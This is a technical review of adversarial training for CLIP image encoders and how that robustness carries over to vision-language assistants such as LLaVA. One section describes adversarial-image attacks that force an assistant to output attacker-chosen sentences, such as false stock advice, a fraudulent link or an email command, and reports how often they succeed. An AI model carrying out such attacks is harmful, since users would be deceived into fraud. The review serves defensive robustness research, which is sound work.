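Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by more than this on either kind of data. With attacks at 1/255 during training, the same encoder reached 51.4% clean accuracy with TeCoA on ImageNet and 55.8% with the team's own method on a million web pictures. Training on ImageNet probably makes the loss worse.

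### Adversarial training from the start

The strongest evidence that ImageNet is the problem comes from ΔCLIP, which Wang and colleagues trained from scratch on DataComp-1B, a very large collection of image-text pairs from the internet. They first trained a text encoder on unaltered data and froze it. They then trained the image encoder on CLIP's usual task of matching images with texts, but used PGD to alter the images in each batch to make the model pair them with the wrong texts. To limit computation, they used small images and few attack steps for most of the training.

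| Stage | Image size | PGD steps | Radius | Pictures processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 × 112 | 2 | 4/255 | 5.12 billion |
| 2 | 224 × 224 | 3 | 4/255 | 512 million |
| 3 | 336 × 336 | 4 | 8/255 | 128 million |

The next table compares ΔCLIP with the ViT-L/14 versions of TeCoA4 and FARE4 under attacks at 4/255. The average leaves out ImageNet.

| Dataset | ΔCLIP clean | ΔCLIP attacked | TeCoA4 attacked | FARE4 attacked |
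|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.8% | 60.0% | 42.5% | 35.4% |
| StanfordCars | 91.7% | 88.0% | 8.5% | 12.7% |
| Flowers | 77.0% | 66.8% | 12.4% | 12.2% |
| FGVCAircraft | 40.3% | 30.4% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| DTD | 60.0% | 45.4% | 16.8% | 17.3% |
| Caltech101 | 85.1% | 80.4% | 61.0% | 64.0% |
| OxfordPets | 92.1% | 78.6% | 55.2% | 50.8% |
| CIFAR10 | 95.1% | 68.0% | 29.7% | 27.2% |
| CIFAR100 | 78.1% | 43.8% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
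| EuroSAT | 37.8% | 5.0% | 6.5% | 11.1% |
| **Average of nine** | 73.0% | 56.3% | 23.3% | 23.8% |

ΔCLIP leads the other two models by 17.5 and 24.6 points even on ImageNet, their source dataset. Its average clean accuracy on the nine other datasets is as high as that of OpenAI's undefended CLIP at the same image size (72.7%), while FARE4 averages 56.6%.

Fine-grained classes are not inherently hard to defend. Under attack, ΔCLIP keeps 96% of its clean accuracy on 196 car models, compared with 80% on ImageNet. This weakens one suspected explanation for FARE4's poor robustness on the same cars, which was that similar classes leave the correct one with too small a lead.

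Web data seem to include an unusually large number of car pictures. OpenCLIP, an undefended model of the same size as OpenAI's ViT-L/14 but trained on a different web collection, classifies 89.6% of unaltered car pictures correctly, compared with 77.9% for OpenAI's model. Satellite pictures are presumably much rarer online. On EuroSAT, a satellite dataset, both undefended models classify about 62% of unaltered pictures correctly. ΔCLIP classifies far fewer correctly and does worse than guessing under attack, so even very broad adversarial training evidently leaves some kinds of picture unprotected.

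### What else could explain the gap

Wang and colleagues hypothesize that TeCoA and FARE do worse because they overfit to ImageNet. But ΔCLIP differs from those models in much more than its data. It uses a larger network (ViT-H/14) and larger images. Half its training texts are captions written by a model, and a second loss trains it to generate captions. Its last training stage also used attacks with twice the radius of those in the test.

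The difference in compute is enormous. ΔCLIP processed about 5.76 billion pictures, counting repeats, and took about a week on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips. Two passes over ImageNet, as in FARE's fine-tuning, come to about 2.6 million pictures, or less than a two-thousandth as many. (TeCoA4 and FARE4 did start from a CLIP model that had already seen hundreds of millions of pictures, but without attacks.)

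Network size alone probably accounts for only a small part of the gap. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* gives results for TeCoA4 and FARE4 with the small ViT-B/32 encoder and the much larger ViT-L/14. Under attacks at 4/255, the larger encoder raises the average over 13 unseen datasets by 8.9 points for each method. On cars, it raises FARE4 from 2.8% to 12.7%, but the next step up in network size would have to add another 75 points to explain ΔCLIP's 88.0%.

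To isolate the effect of the data, researchers would have to train the same network twice with the same loss, attack and number of updates. One run would use ImageNet pictures and the other an equally large random sample of web pictures, with captions from the same model for both. A third run, with many more distinct web pictures but the same number of updates, would separate the effect of broader data from that of longer training. This would take a great deal of compute at ΔCLIP's scale, but a similar comparison is feasible with fine-tuning.

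Adversarial pretraining on image-text pairs predates ΔCLIP. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) cite work going back to 2020 in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*. They describe the approach as computationally intensive, which is why they and most other researchers fine-tune instead.

### Copying the pretraining recipe

AdvFLYP, the method from *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, resumes CLIP's original training with attacked pictures. Xing and colleagues couldn't use OpenAI's private training data, so they drew a million image-text pairs from LAION-400M, a public web collection. This is slightly fewer pictures than ImageNet has. One training step works like this:

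1. Take 256 pictures and their texts, and embed the texts with the frozen text encoder.
2. Run two steps of PGD at 1/255 on all 256 pictures together, to make the model match them with the wrong texts.
3. Update the image encoder so that each attacked picture matches its own text again.

The full version of AdvFLYP adds PMG-AFT's penalties on changed probabilities and another penalty on changed embeddings. Its accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 averages 37.7% on the 14 other datasets, compared with 34.9% without the penalties. TeCoA and PMG-AFT, both trained on ImageNet, average 32.2% and 33.9%.

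The matching loss can't explain this gain. On ImageNet, with class names as the texts, it gave a robust accuracy of 31.2%, a point below TeCoA. One likely reason is that a batch can contain two Labrador images with identical texts, and the loss treats each image's text as wrong for the other.

The team also used a model to caption each ImageNet picture, then fine-tuned on those captions. This is the closest available experiment to the controlled comparison. All scores are measured under AutoAttack with a perturbation size of 1/255.

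| Pictures and texts | ImageNet | 14 other datasets | Cars | Scenes (SUN397) | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, class names (PMG-AFT) | 37.2% | 33.9% | 14.5% | 29.3% | 62.4% |
| ImageNet, generated captions | 34.3% | 36.9% | 19.3% | 29.0% | 65.0% |
| Web pictures with their own texts | 29.5% | 37.7% | 24.6% | 34.4% | 59.9% |

About 3 of the 3.8 points between the first and last rows come with the captions, and only 0.8 with the web pictures. That 0.8 is an average of larger gains and losses. The web pictures add 5.3 points on cars and 5.5 on scenes, but lower the score on pets by 5.1. Broader data seem to help mainly with what ImageNet lacks, and ImageNet already has many classes of dogs and cats.

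The comparison may understate the value of web pictures, because their texts are noisy, while the generated captions describe each ImageNet picture fairly carefully. Giving both sets of pictures captions of the same quality would show how much the pictures alone contribute. On the other hand, the team ended training when robust accuracy on TinyImageNet stopped improving. TinyImageNet is drawn from ImageNet, so if the team also used this rule for the baselines, they could hardly have detected overfitting to ImageNet, and PMG-AFT might have transferred better with a different rule.

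Training on ImageNet gives less of an advantage when only the style of the pictures changes. Under ten steps of PGD at 1/255, PMG-AFT leads AdvFLYP 39.4% to 31.2% on ImageNet, but AdvFLYP leads 42.5% to 41.0% on ImageNet-R's paintings and cartoons. PMG-AFT's extra robustness therefore depends on ImageNet's photographs and not only on its class names.

The amount of data also matters. With 100,000 web pairs instead of a million, AdvFLYP's average under AutoAttack falls from 37.7% to 31.8%, still within about two points of PMG-AFT, which used more than ten times as many labelled pictures. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of pairs up to a million, and Xing and colleagues expect it to keep rising. In these experiments, switching the 100,000-pair version from ViT-B/32 to ViT-B/16, which divides the picture into smaller patches, raised its average to 33.6%, about a third of the gain from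 using ten times as much data.

Training both encoders, instead of keeping the text encoder frozen, lowered robust accuracy from 37.7% to 33.9%. The attack changes only the images, so training the text encoder mainly risks distorting the text embeddings that the images should match.

AdvFLYP keeps its advantage at larger radii, though the scores are low. Its full version scores 20.4% at 2/255 and 4.0% at 4/255, compared with 17.0% and 2.3% for PMG-AFT. All of these models were trained only at 1/255, so the results are little evidence of whether a million web pictures could bring a fine-tuned model closer to ΔCLIP at 4/255.

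### Captions in place of class names

*Quality Text, Robust Vision* tests captions at that larger radius. Its method, QT-AFT, uses ImageNet pictures but replaces each class name with a description of up to about 50 words, written by a vision-language model. Unlike "a photo of a dog", a caption that also mentions the grass, the red collar or the fence behind the dog trains the network to protect those features, which may matter for other datasets.

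The training loss adds a caption term to FARE's. With c_i for the caption of picture x_i, z_i for the attacked picture, and s for the scale factor as before, it is

$$\|\phi(z_i)-\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x_i)\|_2^2 \;-\; \lambda \log \frac{e^{\,s\cos(\phi(z_i),\,\psi(c_i))}}{\sum_j e^{\,s\cos(\phi(z_i),\,\psi(c_j))}}$$

The sum runs over the captions in the batch, and λ is 10. PGD maximizes this loss, which moves the attacked image's embedding away from both its original embedding and its caption, and training then moves it back toward both.

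Measurements on 10,000 ImageNet images show why the text used for the attack might matter. Unaltered images had an average similarity of 0.285 to their class name and 0.313 to their caption. Attacking the class name lowered these to 0.120 and 0.203, respectively, while attacking the caption lowered them to 0.199 and 0.100. Each attack reduced similarity to its target text more than to the other text, so a network trained against only one attack gets less practice at resisting the other.

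Researchers fine-tuned ViT-B/16 at 4/255 and tested it with AutoAttack at the same radius on 16 other datasets. To test what the captions contribute, they also trained a version that replaced the captions with class names but kept FARE's loss term.

| Method | Clean, 16 datasets | Robust, 16 datasets | Robust, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 43.3% | 21.8% | 32.8% |
| FARE | 50.3% | 22.4% | 20.0% |
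| FARE's term with class names | 49.7% | 23.3% | 26.9% |
| FARE's term with captions (QT-AFT) | 51.6% | 25.8% | 19.6% |

Training with captions instead of class names raises the average score on other datasets by 2.5 points and lowers the ImageNet score by 7.3 points. This agrees well with AdvFLYP's result for captioned ImageNet, although the networks, radii and losses differ. The training text evidently affects transfer even when the images stay the same, so part of ImageNet's narrowness comes from its labels.

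It's less clear which words help. The designers conclude that adjectives and adverbs matter, because removing them cut average robust accuracy from 25.8% to 24.3%. But accuracy was still 25.6% when captions were reduced to their nouns, which also removes adjectives and adverbs. These results are hard to reconcile unless differences of a point or so are partly due to chance. If so, most of the benefit may come from naming more of the things in the picture.

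Many class names in the texture dataset DTD are adjectives such as "striped". In these word experiments, robust accuracy on DTD rose from 14.6% to 20.8% when the captions contained no nouns. But all the DTD scores in these experiments are multiples of 1/96 after rounding, which suggests that the test used only 96 pictures. If so, the gain amounts to six pictures, too few to support a conclusion about nouns.

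The advantage of captions is smaller with a larger encoder. With ViT-L/14, QT-AFT averages 24.7% on 12 datasets and FARE 25.5%. QT-AFT trails because of PCAM, the tissue dataset where constant answers score well. Without PCAM, QT-AFT leads by 0.8 points (24.3% to 23.5%), compared with 3.9 points with the smaller encoder. Clean accuracy still improves with the larger encoder, from 54.5% to 57.2%.

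### Attacks built on one wording

Captions describe individual pictures, but more detailed text can also describe a whole class. Zhang and colleagues (not the team that compared CLIP with XCiT-L12) altered pictures from six animal classes to lower their similarity to "A photo of a" followed by the class name, and succeeded with every picture. When they compared the same pictures with a language model's descriptions of how each animal looks, similarity had fallen for only 64.8% of them. When they matched such descriptions to separate regions of each picture, it had fallen for 28.6%.

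These percentages do not show that the other attacks failed, because an attacked picture can become more similar to its correct class and still be misclassified if its similarity to another class increases more. An attacker who knows the richer descriptions could also target them directly. Still, the measurements suggest that training on attacks against a single wording gives the network a limited range of examples.

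SAFT, the team's remedy, attacks several descriptions at once:

1. A language model answers the question of what each class looks like, several times over.
2. CLIP's text encoder compares each answer with the class name, and the five most similar answers are kept. This is meant to remove invented details, such as a dog with wings.
3. PGD alters the picture to lower its average similarity to the five descriptions.
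4. Training raises that average again on the altered picture.

For a picture x of class y, with descriptions t_y^(1) to t_y^(5), the attack in step 3 solves

$$\min_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} \cos\big(\phi(z), \psi(t_y^{(k)})\big)$$

The team fine-tuned ViT-B/32 on TinyImageNet with a perturbation radius of 1/255 and built SAFT on the loss of TGA-ZSR, the method that preserves CLIP's text-guided attention. Under 100 steps of PGD at the same radius, SAFT averaged 35.4% on 15 other datasets, compared with 31.5% for TGA-ZSR. Without the filter in step 2, SAFT scored 33.6%. SAFT also beat TGA-ZSR with each of 13 text templates on three datasets, so its advantage does not depend on one wording at test time.

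Under AutoAttack, a stronger attack, SAFT's lead over TGA-ZSR shrinks from 3.9 points to 1.2 (30.1% against 28.9%). With ImageNet as the source dataset, PMG-AFT had the highest robust accuracy on the other datasets, and SAFT's advantage was in clean accuracy.

The AutoAttack scores are in doubt. On TinyImageNet, TGA-ZSR scores 49.0% under AutoAttack and 47.9% under PGD, although AutoAttack is supposed to be the stronger attack. Xing and colleagues trained TGA-ZSR on ImageNet and found that it averaged 37.9% under PGD at 1/255 but 0.07% under AutoAttack. A drop like this usually means that the model was never robust and that PGD failed because it relied on misleading gradients.

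TGA-ZSR doesn't always fail in this way. In *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models*, a version trained with ten-step attacks at 4/255 averaged 23.3% under AutoAttack at that radius. Xing and colleagues trained with only two attack steps, which may explain the weakness. SAFT also uses two steps and TGA-ZSR's loss, so its results need an independent test with the full AutoAttack.

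### Merging two kinds of robustness

Combining networks that have learned different things from ImageNet takes fewer resources than using broader data and richer texts. A merged network might have both TeCoA's strength on ImageNet and FARE's strength elsewhere. The simplest way to merge two networks of the same design is to average each pair of corresponding weights. This adds no computation at inference, but it can fail badly because the midpoint between two good sets of weights is not necessarily good.

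*Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* reports that networks trained separately with different losses drift apart, which makes the combination unstable. Its method, CARE, trains the two side by side from the same CLIP encoder. One uses TeCoA's loss and the other FARE's. An added term keeps the TeCoA network's embeddings of unaltered pictures close to the FARE network's, and another keeps the FARE network's class scores close to the TeCoA network's. After every training step, CARE updates a third set of weights:

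$$\theta_{\mathrm{merged}} \leftarrow 0.999\,\theta_{\mathrm{merged}} + 0.001 \cdot \frac{\theta_{\mathrm{TeCoA}} + \theta_{\mathrm{FARE}}}{2}$$

The merged network therefore moves a thousandth of the way towards the midpoint of the other two at each step. The results below are for ViT-L/14 with a radius of 4/255 in both training and testing.

| Network | ImageNet, robust | 13 unseen datasets, robust | 13 unseen datasets, clean |
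|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA4, trained alone | 44.3% | 31.9% | 54.2% |
| FARE4, trained alone | 33.3% | 32.4% | 61.1% |
| TeCoA network within CARE | 49.4% | 28.4% | 50.5% |
| FARE network within CARE | 37.6% | 33.3% | 61.4% |
| CARE4, merged | 47.1% | 34.5% | 62.2% |

On the unseen datasets, the merged network beats both of the networks it averages, and on ImageNet it scores only 2.3 points below the better one. So averaging can combine robustness from two different losses, at least when the networks stay close together during training. Some of the gain may come from averaging over many training steps, which can also improve a single network. With the smaller ViT-B/32 encoder, CARE still leads on unseen datasets (25.6% against 23.5% for FARE), but it falls behind TeCoA on ImageNet (25.4% against 28.6%).

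Both of CARE's networks train on ImageNet, so it does not test the breadth of the data. Its merged network classifies only 8.4% of attacked cars correctly at 4/255. QT-AFT, with the same type of encoder and radius, reaches 11.8%, so neither merging nor captions raised an ImageNet-trained model above FARE4's 12.7%. The only large improvements on cars in these experiments came with web data. In AdvFLYP's comparison at 1/255, captions and web pictures together raised the score from 14.5% to 24.6%, and ΔCLIP reached 88.0% at 4/255 with a far larger training run.

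## From image classification to captioning and question answering

Vision-language assistants generate text about images, and many of them use CLIP's image encoder. Replacing that encoder with a robust one makes the assistant much harder to attack, even without retraining the other parts. However, if the robust encoder was fine-tuned on ImageNet, an attack at 4/255 can still cut the assistant's score by about half or more. Assistants whose encoders had far more adversarial training do much better.

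### What an assistant takes from the encoder

Schlarmann and colleagues tested two assistants, LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo, which both use CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder. LLaVA's projection layer converts the encoder's output into vectors like those its language model uses for words. The language model then processes the picture and the user's question as one sequence. OpenFlamingo instead uses cross-attention, which lets layers of its language model draw on the image features while it generates text.

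ViT-L/14 divides a picture into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and computes a vector for each patch, plus one summary vector that CLIP turns into its embedding. A zero-shot classifier uses only that embedding, but LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use all of the vectors, which LLaVA takes from the second-to-last layer.

FARE's loss directly constrains only the summary vector, but these assistants depend on the patch vectors. The argument that a stable embedding protects every zero-shot classifier therefore doesn't cover these assistants, and only experiments can show how far the protection extends to the patch vectors. Schlarmann and colleagues also tried a loss on all the vectors, but it took more memory and computing time and brought no improvement.

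### Scoring text under attack

Researchers usually score captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions but gives less weight to common phrases. CIDEr isn't a percentage and can exceed 100. They score answers to questions with VQA accuracy, which compares a model's answer with those of ten people and gives full credit if at least three of them gave the same answer.

To attack an assistant, one needs a loss for text. With z for the altered picture, q for the question or instruction, and y₁ to y_T for the words of a reference answer, it is

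$$\ell(z,y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p\big(y_t \mid z, q, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}\big)$$

The attack changes the picture to raise this loss, following the gradient back through the language model and the encoder to the pixels. Making one correct caption improbable may still leave another likely. Schlarmann and colleagues therefore attack each of the five human captions in turn, with 100 steps of APGD per caption, and stop attacking a COCO picture once its CIDEr score is below 10. For questions, they attack the five most common human answers and also try to make the model give the useless answers "Maybe" and "Word". The early attacks use low-precision arithmetic to save time, and only the pictures on which they fail go through a slower, more precise attack.

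They attacked 500 random pictures from each dataset and measured clean scores on all available pictures.

### Swapping the encoder

The next table shows LLaVA's scores after Schlarmann and colleagues replaced only its encoder. COCO and Flickr30k test captioning, scored by CIDEr. VQAv2 and TextVQA test question answering, scored by accuracy in percent, and TextVQA's questions are about text in the image. The attacks have a radius of 4/255.

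| Dataset | CLIP clean | CLIP attacked | TeCoA4 clean | TeCoA4 attacked | FARE4 clean | FARE4 attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 115.5 | 3.1 | 88.3 | 35.3 | 102.4 | 40.9 |
| Flickr30k | 77.5 | 1.0 | 48.6 | 19.5 | 61.6 | 22.8 |
| VQAv2 | 74.5 | 0.0 | 63.2 | 31.7 | 68.3 | 30.5 |
| TextVQA | 37.1 | 0.0 | 20.7 | 9.3 | 27.6 | 10.9 |

With FARE4, LLaVA keeps 40% of its caption score on COCO, 45% of its accuracy on VQAv2 and 39% on TextVQA. As a zero-shot classifier, the same encoder keeps 53% of its average accuracy at this radius. Robustness clearly carries over to text answers, though somewhat less than to class labels. The scales differ too much for a close comparison.

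FARE4's advantage over TeCoA4 is clearest on unaltered pictures, which makes sense because FARE keeps the features close to those that LLaVA's language model was trained on. Under attack, the gaps on the two question datasets are only 1.2 and 1.6 points. With 500 pictures, an accuracy of 30% has a standard error of about 2 points, so those gaps could easily be due to chance.

Robustness also depends on the rest of the assistant, not just the image encoder. In OpenFlamingo, FARE4 preserves 46% of the clean accuracy on VQAv2, about the same share as in LLaVA, but only 31% of the COCO score (22.8 of 74.1) and 16% of the accuracy on TextVQA (2.9 of 18.6).

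Some of the remaining accuracy on VQAv2 may not depend on the picture. Many of the dataset's questions have a yes-or-no answer, and an assistant that ignored the picture would still get some right. Those answers would count as robust, as a constant classifier's would, because changing the picture would not change them.

The robust encoders also make LLaVA less reliable at judging whether a named object is present in a picture. On POPE, which tests this, its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) is 84.5 with CLIP, 76.3 with FARE4 and 72.2 with TeCoA4. Accuracy on science questions falls less, from 64.5% with CLIP to 62.3% with FARE4. Using a larger language model doesn't prevent the loss in performance. The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA scores 119.1 on COCO with CLIP and 101.4 with FARE4, while the 7-billion-parameter version scores 115.5 and 102.4.

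The same swap looks far more successful under a weaker attack. In *PDA*, Xu, Luo and Liu (2026) attacked LLaVA with PGD at 2/255. With a FARE encoder, LLaVA still scored 70.3% on VQAv2, or 85% of its clean accuracy, but undefended LLaVA also scored 44.5%. At the same radius, the attack of Schlarmann and colleagues leaves undefended LLaVA with 2.9%, and LLaVA with a FARE encoder with 35% to 41%, depending on the version. The tests are not identical, since undefended LLaVA's clean scores also differ (86.2% and 74.5%), but most of the gap probably comes from the attack.

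Xu and colleagues compared assistants without any defence on attacked VQAv2 pictures. Two newer assistants, InternVL3 and Ovis2, scored 69.6% and 88.0%. These scores are weak evidence that they would withstand a strong attack, because LLaVA scored 47.2% in the same comparison and a stronger attack breaks it almost completely.

### Forcing an exact sentence

An attacker may want a particular answer rather than just any wrong one. For example, a picture on a website could look normal to a user but make the user's assistant recommend a fraudulent link. To do this, the attacker replaces y in the loss above with the desired sentence and changes the picture to lower the loss.

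Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA output six chosen sentences by altering its input images. The sentences included false advice to sell stocks, a link to a website and a command to send an email, and each was tested on 25 images. With the plain CLIP encoder, LLaVA output the exact sentence in all 150 cases at attack radii of both 2/255 and 4/255. With FARE4 or TeCoA4, it never did. With FARE2 and TeCoA2, which were fine-tuned at only 2/255, no attack succeeded at that radius, but at 4/255 the attack succeeded in 3 of 150 cases with FARE2 and 5 with TeCoA2.

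To force a specific sentence, the attack has to make the assistant choose every word in the right order, which usually takes many more steps than spoiling a caption. At 2/255, 500 steps often fail even against plain CLIP, so finding no successes against FARE4 after 500 steps would have been weak evidence that it is robust. Schlarmann and colleagues ran 10,000 steps. Their attack always succeeded against plain CLIP and never against FARE4, which is much stronger evidence.

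No successes in 150 attempts shows only, with 95% confidence, that this attack's success rate is below about 2%. The test also requires the exact sentence, so it counts an attack as failed even if the model gives the same false advice in other words.

### Building an assistant around a robust encoder

FARE was designed to fit into an assistant that has already been trained. The alternative is to train the assistant around a robust encoder, which takes more work but lets the language model adapt to the new features. Wang and colleagues did this with ΔCLIP, an encoder they had adversarially trained on web data. They trained the resulting assistant, ΔLLaVA, on unaltered images using LLaVA's usual procedure.

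Δ²LLaVA adds attacks to this training. For each picture, PGD searches for a change that makes the assistant predict the wrong next words of the answer, and training then adjusts the weights to make the right words more probable. The Δ²LLaVA4 version uses three PGD steps at a radius of 4/255, and Δ²LLaVA8 uses five at 8/255.

| Assistant | COCO clean | COCO 4/255 | COCO 8/255 | VQAv2 clean | VQAv2 4/255 | VQAv2 8/255 |
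|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with CLIP | 121.7 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 71.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| LLaVA with FARE4 | 106.8 | 52.8 | 30.4 | 66.4% | 30.5% | 20.7% |
| ΔLLaVA | 120.1 | 100.1 | 76.4 | 74.8% | 59.6% | 41.1% |
| Δ²LLaVA4 | 116.6 | 104.4 | 79.8 | 73.8% | 64.9% | 43.9% |
| Δ²LLaVA8 | 108.6 | 95.4 | 81.3 | 69.5% | 61.0% | 52.4% |

Most of the improvement comes before the assistant is trained on attacked pictures. At 4/255, ΔLLaVA leads LLaVA with FARE4 by 47 points on COCO and 29 on VQAv2, while Δ²LLaVA4 adds only 4 and 5 more. This training helps more at 8/255, where Δ²LLaVA8 gains 11 points over ΔLLaVA on VQAv2, but it also lowers the score on unaltered pictures by 5 points.

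Even these extra gains may come partly from the encoder rather than the language model. LLaVA's usual recipe keeps the encoder frozen, but Wang and colleagues let its weights change slowly while they trained on attacked pictures, which may have made it still more robust. When they tried the same training with plain CLIP as the encoder, the model collapsed, presumably because a language model can't learn to give correct answers from features that an attacker can change almost at will.

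Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025), in *Robust-LLaVA*, built similar assistants from existing robust encoders. These were very large image classifiers (ViT-H and ViT-G) with adversarial training on web data and then on ImageNet. To see whether their features would suit a language model, the team first fitted a matrix W that maps them to CLIP's embeddings. With φ_r for the robust encoder and φ_c for CLIP's, the matrix minimises the average of

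$$\|\phi_c(x) - W\phi_r(x)\|_2^2$$

over ImageNet pictures. The mapped features can then serve in a zero-shot classifier with CLIP's class texts. Under PGD at 1/255, the two large encoders stayed robust after this mapping. Smaller encoders with adversarial training on ImageNet alone fell below 60% on every dataset.

In LLaVA, the ViT-G encoder scored 76.6 on COCO images attacked at 4/255, compared with 35.1 for FARE4. But it did worse than FARE4 on unaltered images, scoring 110.4 to FARE4's 117.3 on COCO and 24.3% to its 33.4% on TextVQA. ΔLLaVA doesn't share this weakness at reading text. It scored 42.7% on unaltered TextVQA images, while LLaVA with plain CLIP scored 37.0% in the same comparison. This may be because ΔCLIP trained on captions throughout, while the encoders that Malik and colleagues used finished training on ImageNet's class labels, which rarely depend on text in the image.

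Scores from these papers can be compared only within each paper. LLaVA with FARE4 scores 40.9, 52.8 and 35.1 on attacked COCO pictures in the three sets of experiments, although all three use the same encoder and radius. Even its scores on clean pictures range from 102.4 to 117.3.

It is also unclear how much of the advantage over FARE4 comes from the encoder and how much from training the assistant with it. The large encoders differ from FARE4 in size and training data, and FARE4 was paired with a language model trained on plain CLIP's features. Retraining LLaVA with FARE4's encoder on unaltered pictures would separate the two effects.

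Wang and colleagues repeated the forced-sentence test at larger radii, with 5,000 attack steps and ten pictures for each of the six sentences. They also scored how well the text each assistant produced under attack worked as a caption for the original picture.

| Assistant | Forced at 4/255 | Forced at 8/255 | Forced at 16/255 | CIDEr at 4/255 | CIDEr at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with CLIP | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
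| LLaVA with TeCoA4 | 0% | 0% | 26.7% | 65.2 | 54.5 |
| LLaVA with FARE4 | 0% | 1.7% | 65.0% | 80.4 | 57.9 |
| Δ²LLaVA4 | 0% | 0% | 20.0% | 113.3 | 91.3 |
| Δ²LLaVA8 | 0% | 0% | 3.3% | 107.8 | 94.5 |

An assistant can resist the attacker's sentence and still describe the picture badly. TeCoA4 resists better than FARE4 at 16/255, but its captions are worse at the smaller radii. Wang and colleagues suspect that LLaVA with TeCoA4 tends to produce text regardless of the picture, which would make it hard to control through the picture but not very useful.

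At a perturbation size of 16/255, the attack is no longer hidden. In images altered to fool Δ²LLaVA, parts of the attacker's sentence seem to appear as visible text. Repeating this text is a different kind of error from responding to an invisible change.

### When the encoder is trained again

In the swap experiments, the robust encoder stays fixed. Computer vision researchers more often take a network trained on ImageNet and train it again on labelled pictures for a new task. This shows what happens to robustness when the weights change, though it isn't zero-shot use. The results of two well-known studies of this practice seem to conflict on whether robust networks transfer well.

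*Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that they do. When the network was kept fixed and only a new linear classifier was trained on its features, adversarially trained networks matched or beat ordinary ones on all 12 datasets, although they were less accurate on ImageNet. They scored 95.5% against 81.3% on CIFAR10, and 44.2% against 38.5% on aircraft models. Retraining the whole network reduced the differences to 98.7% against 97.7% on CIFAR10, and 86.3% against 86.2% on aircraft. All these scores are for unaltered images.

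FARE4 and TeCoA4, by contrast, lose accuracy on unaltered pictures of aircraft. Salman and colleagues trained a new classifier for each task on labelled examples, so it could use any helpful feature in the network. A zero-shot classifier has to rely on CIP's class texts, and it has no labelled examples to correct the mismatch if fine-tuning moves the picture embeddings away from those texts. Salman and colleagues also chose the best training radius for each dataset, whereas a zero-shot model has to use one radius for everything. For most datasets, the best radius was about a tenth of the one that worked best for CIFAR10 and CIFAR100.

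Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, measured how much performance drops when noise, blur, weather effects and similar corruptions degrade the image. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with versions trained on altered images to resist corruptions. When they froze the network and trained only the object-detection part, noise lowered the ordinary ResNet's detection score by 36% and the most robust version's by 16%. When they retrained the whole network, the robust versions' advantage shrank for detection and for segmentation, which labels every pixel. It disappeared on CIFAR10, where the ordinary ResNet was the most robust.

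Their explanation is that further training can overwrite robustness stored in the weights, but not robustness that comes from the architecture. A Swin Transformer of similar size, which had no robustness training, was the most robust network in detection and segmentation after full retraining. In another test, smaller learning rates preserved more of the robustness but gave lower scores on unaltered pictures, which also fits the explanation. The evidence for the role of architecture is limited because they compared only two architectures.

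These findings are compatible because they answer different questions.

| Study | What happens to the robust network | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Salman and colleagues | frozen, or retrained on labelled pictures | accuracy on unaltered pictures |
| Yamada and Otani | frozen, or retrained on labelled pictures | performance lost to corruptions |
| Schlarmann and colleagues | swapped into a finished assistant | performance under attack |

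Features from a robust network can be a good starting point for a new task even if retraining removes the robustness. Salman and colleagues' accuracy gains and the loss on CIFAR10 are both consistent with the results for FARE in LLaVA, where the encoder is not retrained.

Yamada and Otani also retrained some of Salman and colleagues' adversarially trained networks for detection and segmentation. They concluded that adversarial training doesn't help robustness to corruptions transfer, but their data support only the narrower claim that robustness on ImageNet was a poor guide to robustness on the new tasks. The network trained at the smallest radius resisted corruptions best on ImageNet, but after retraining it lost the largest share of its score to them. Networks trained at larger radii lost a smaller share, though they started from lower clean scores.

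### What theory guarantees for a fixed encoder

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, proved a limit on how much an attack can hurt a new classifier. They assume a fixed encoder g and a linear classifier with weight matrix W on top of it. If ℓ is the classifier's loss, then for any set of n pictures

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\max_{\|\delta\|<\varepsilon}\ell(x_i+\delta)-\ell(x_i)\Big) \;\le\; C\,L(W)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|\delta\|<\varepsilon}\|g(x_i+\delta)-g(x_i)\|_2$$

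The left side is the average damage from the attack. The sum on the right measures how far an attacker can move the encoder's output and doesn't depend on the labels or the task. For the usual cross-entropy loss, C is 2 and L(W) is the length of the longest row of W. A classifier with smaller weights therefore has a tighter limit on the damage, and adding a penalty on large weights reduced the damage in most of the paper's tests.

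They checked the theorem on three new tasks, using an encoder adversarially trained on ImageNet. The third column of the table gives the value of the right side of the inequality.

| New task | Average displacement | Limit on the loss increase | Measured increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Image (photographs) | 2.75 | 7.7 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR10 | 15.7 | 60 | 4.14 |
| Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes) | 53.2 | 213 | 9.4 |

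The limit is 14 to 55 times the measured increase, so it is too loose to predict the size of the increase, but it ranks the three tasks correctly. The displacements differ even though they come from the same encoder, so an encoder's stability depends on the images as well as on its training.

A second theorem by Nern and colleagues guarantees that the prediction for a single picture won't change if the displacement is smaller than the picture's distance from the nearest class boundary. The condition is the same as for CLIP's class texts, except that learned weights replace the text embeddings. With the ImageNet encoder, almost no picture from CIFAR10 or Fashion-MNIST met this condition.

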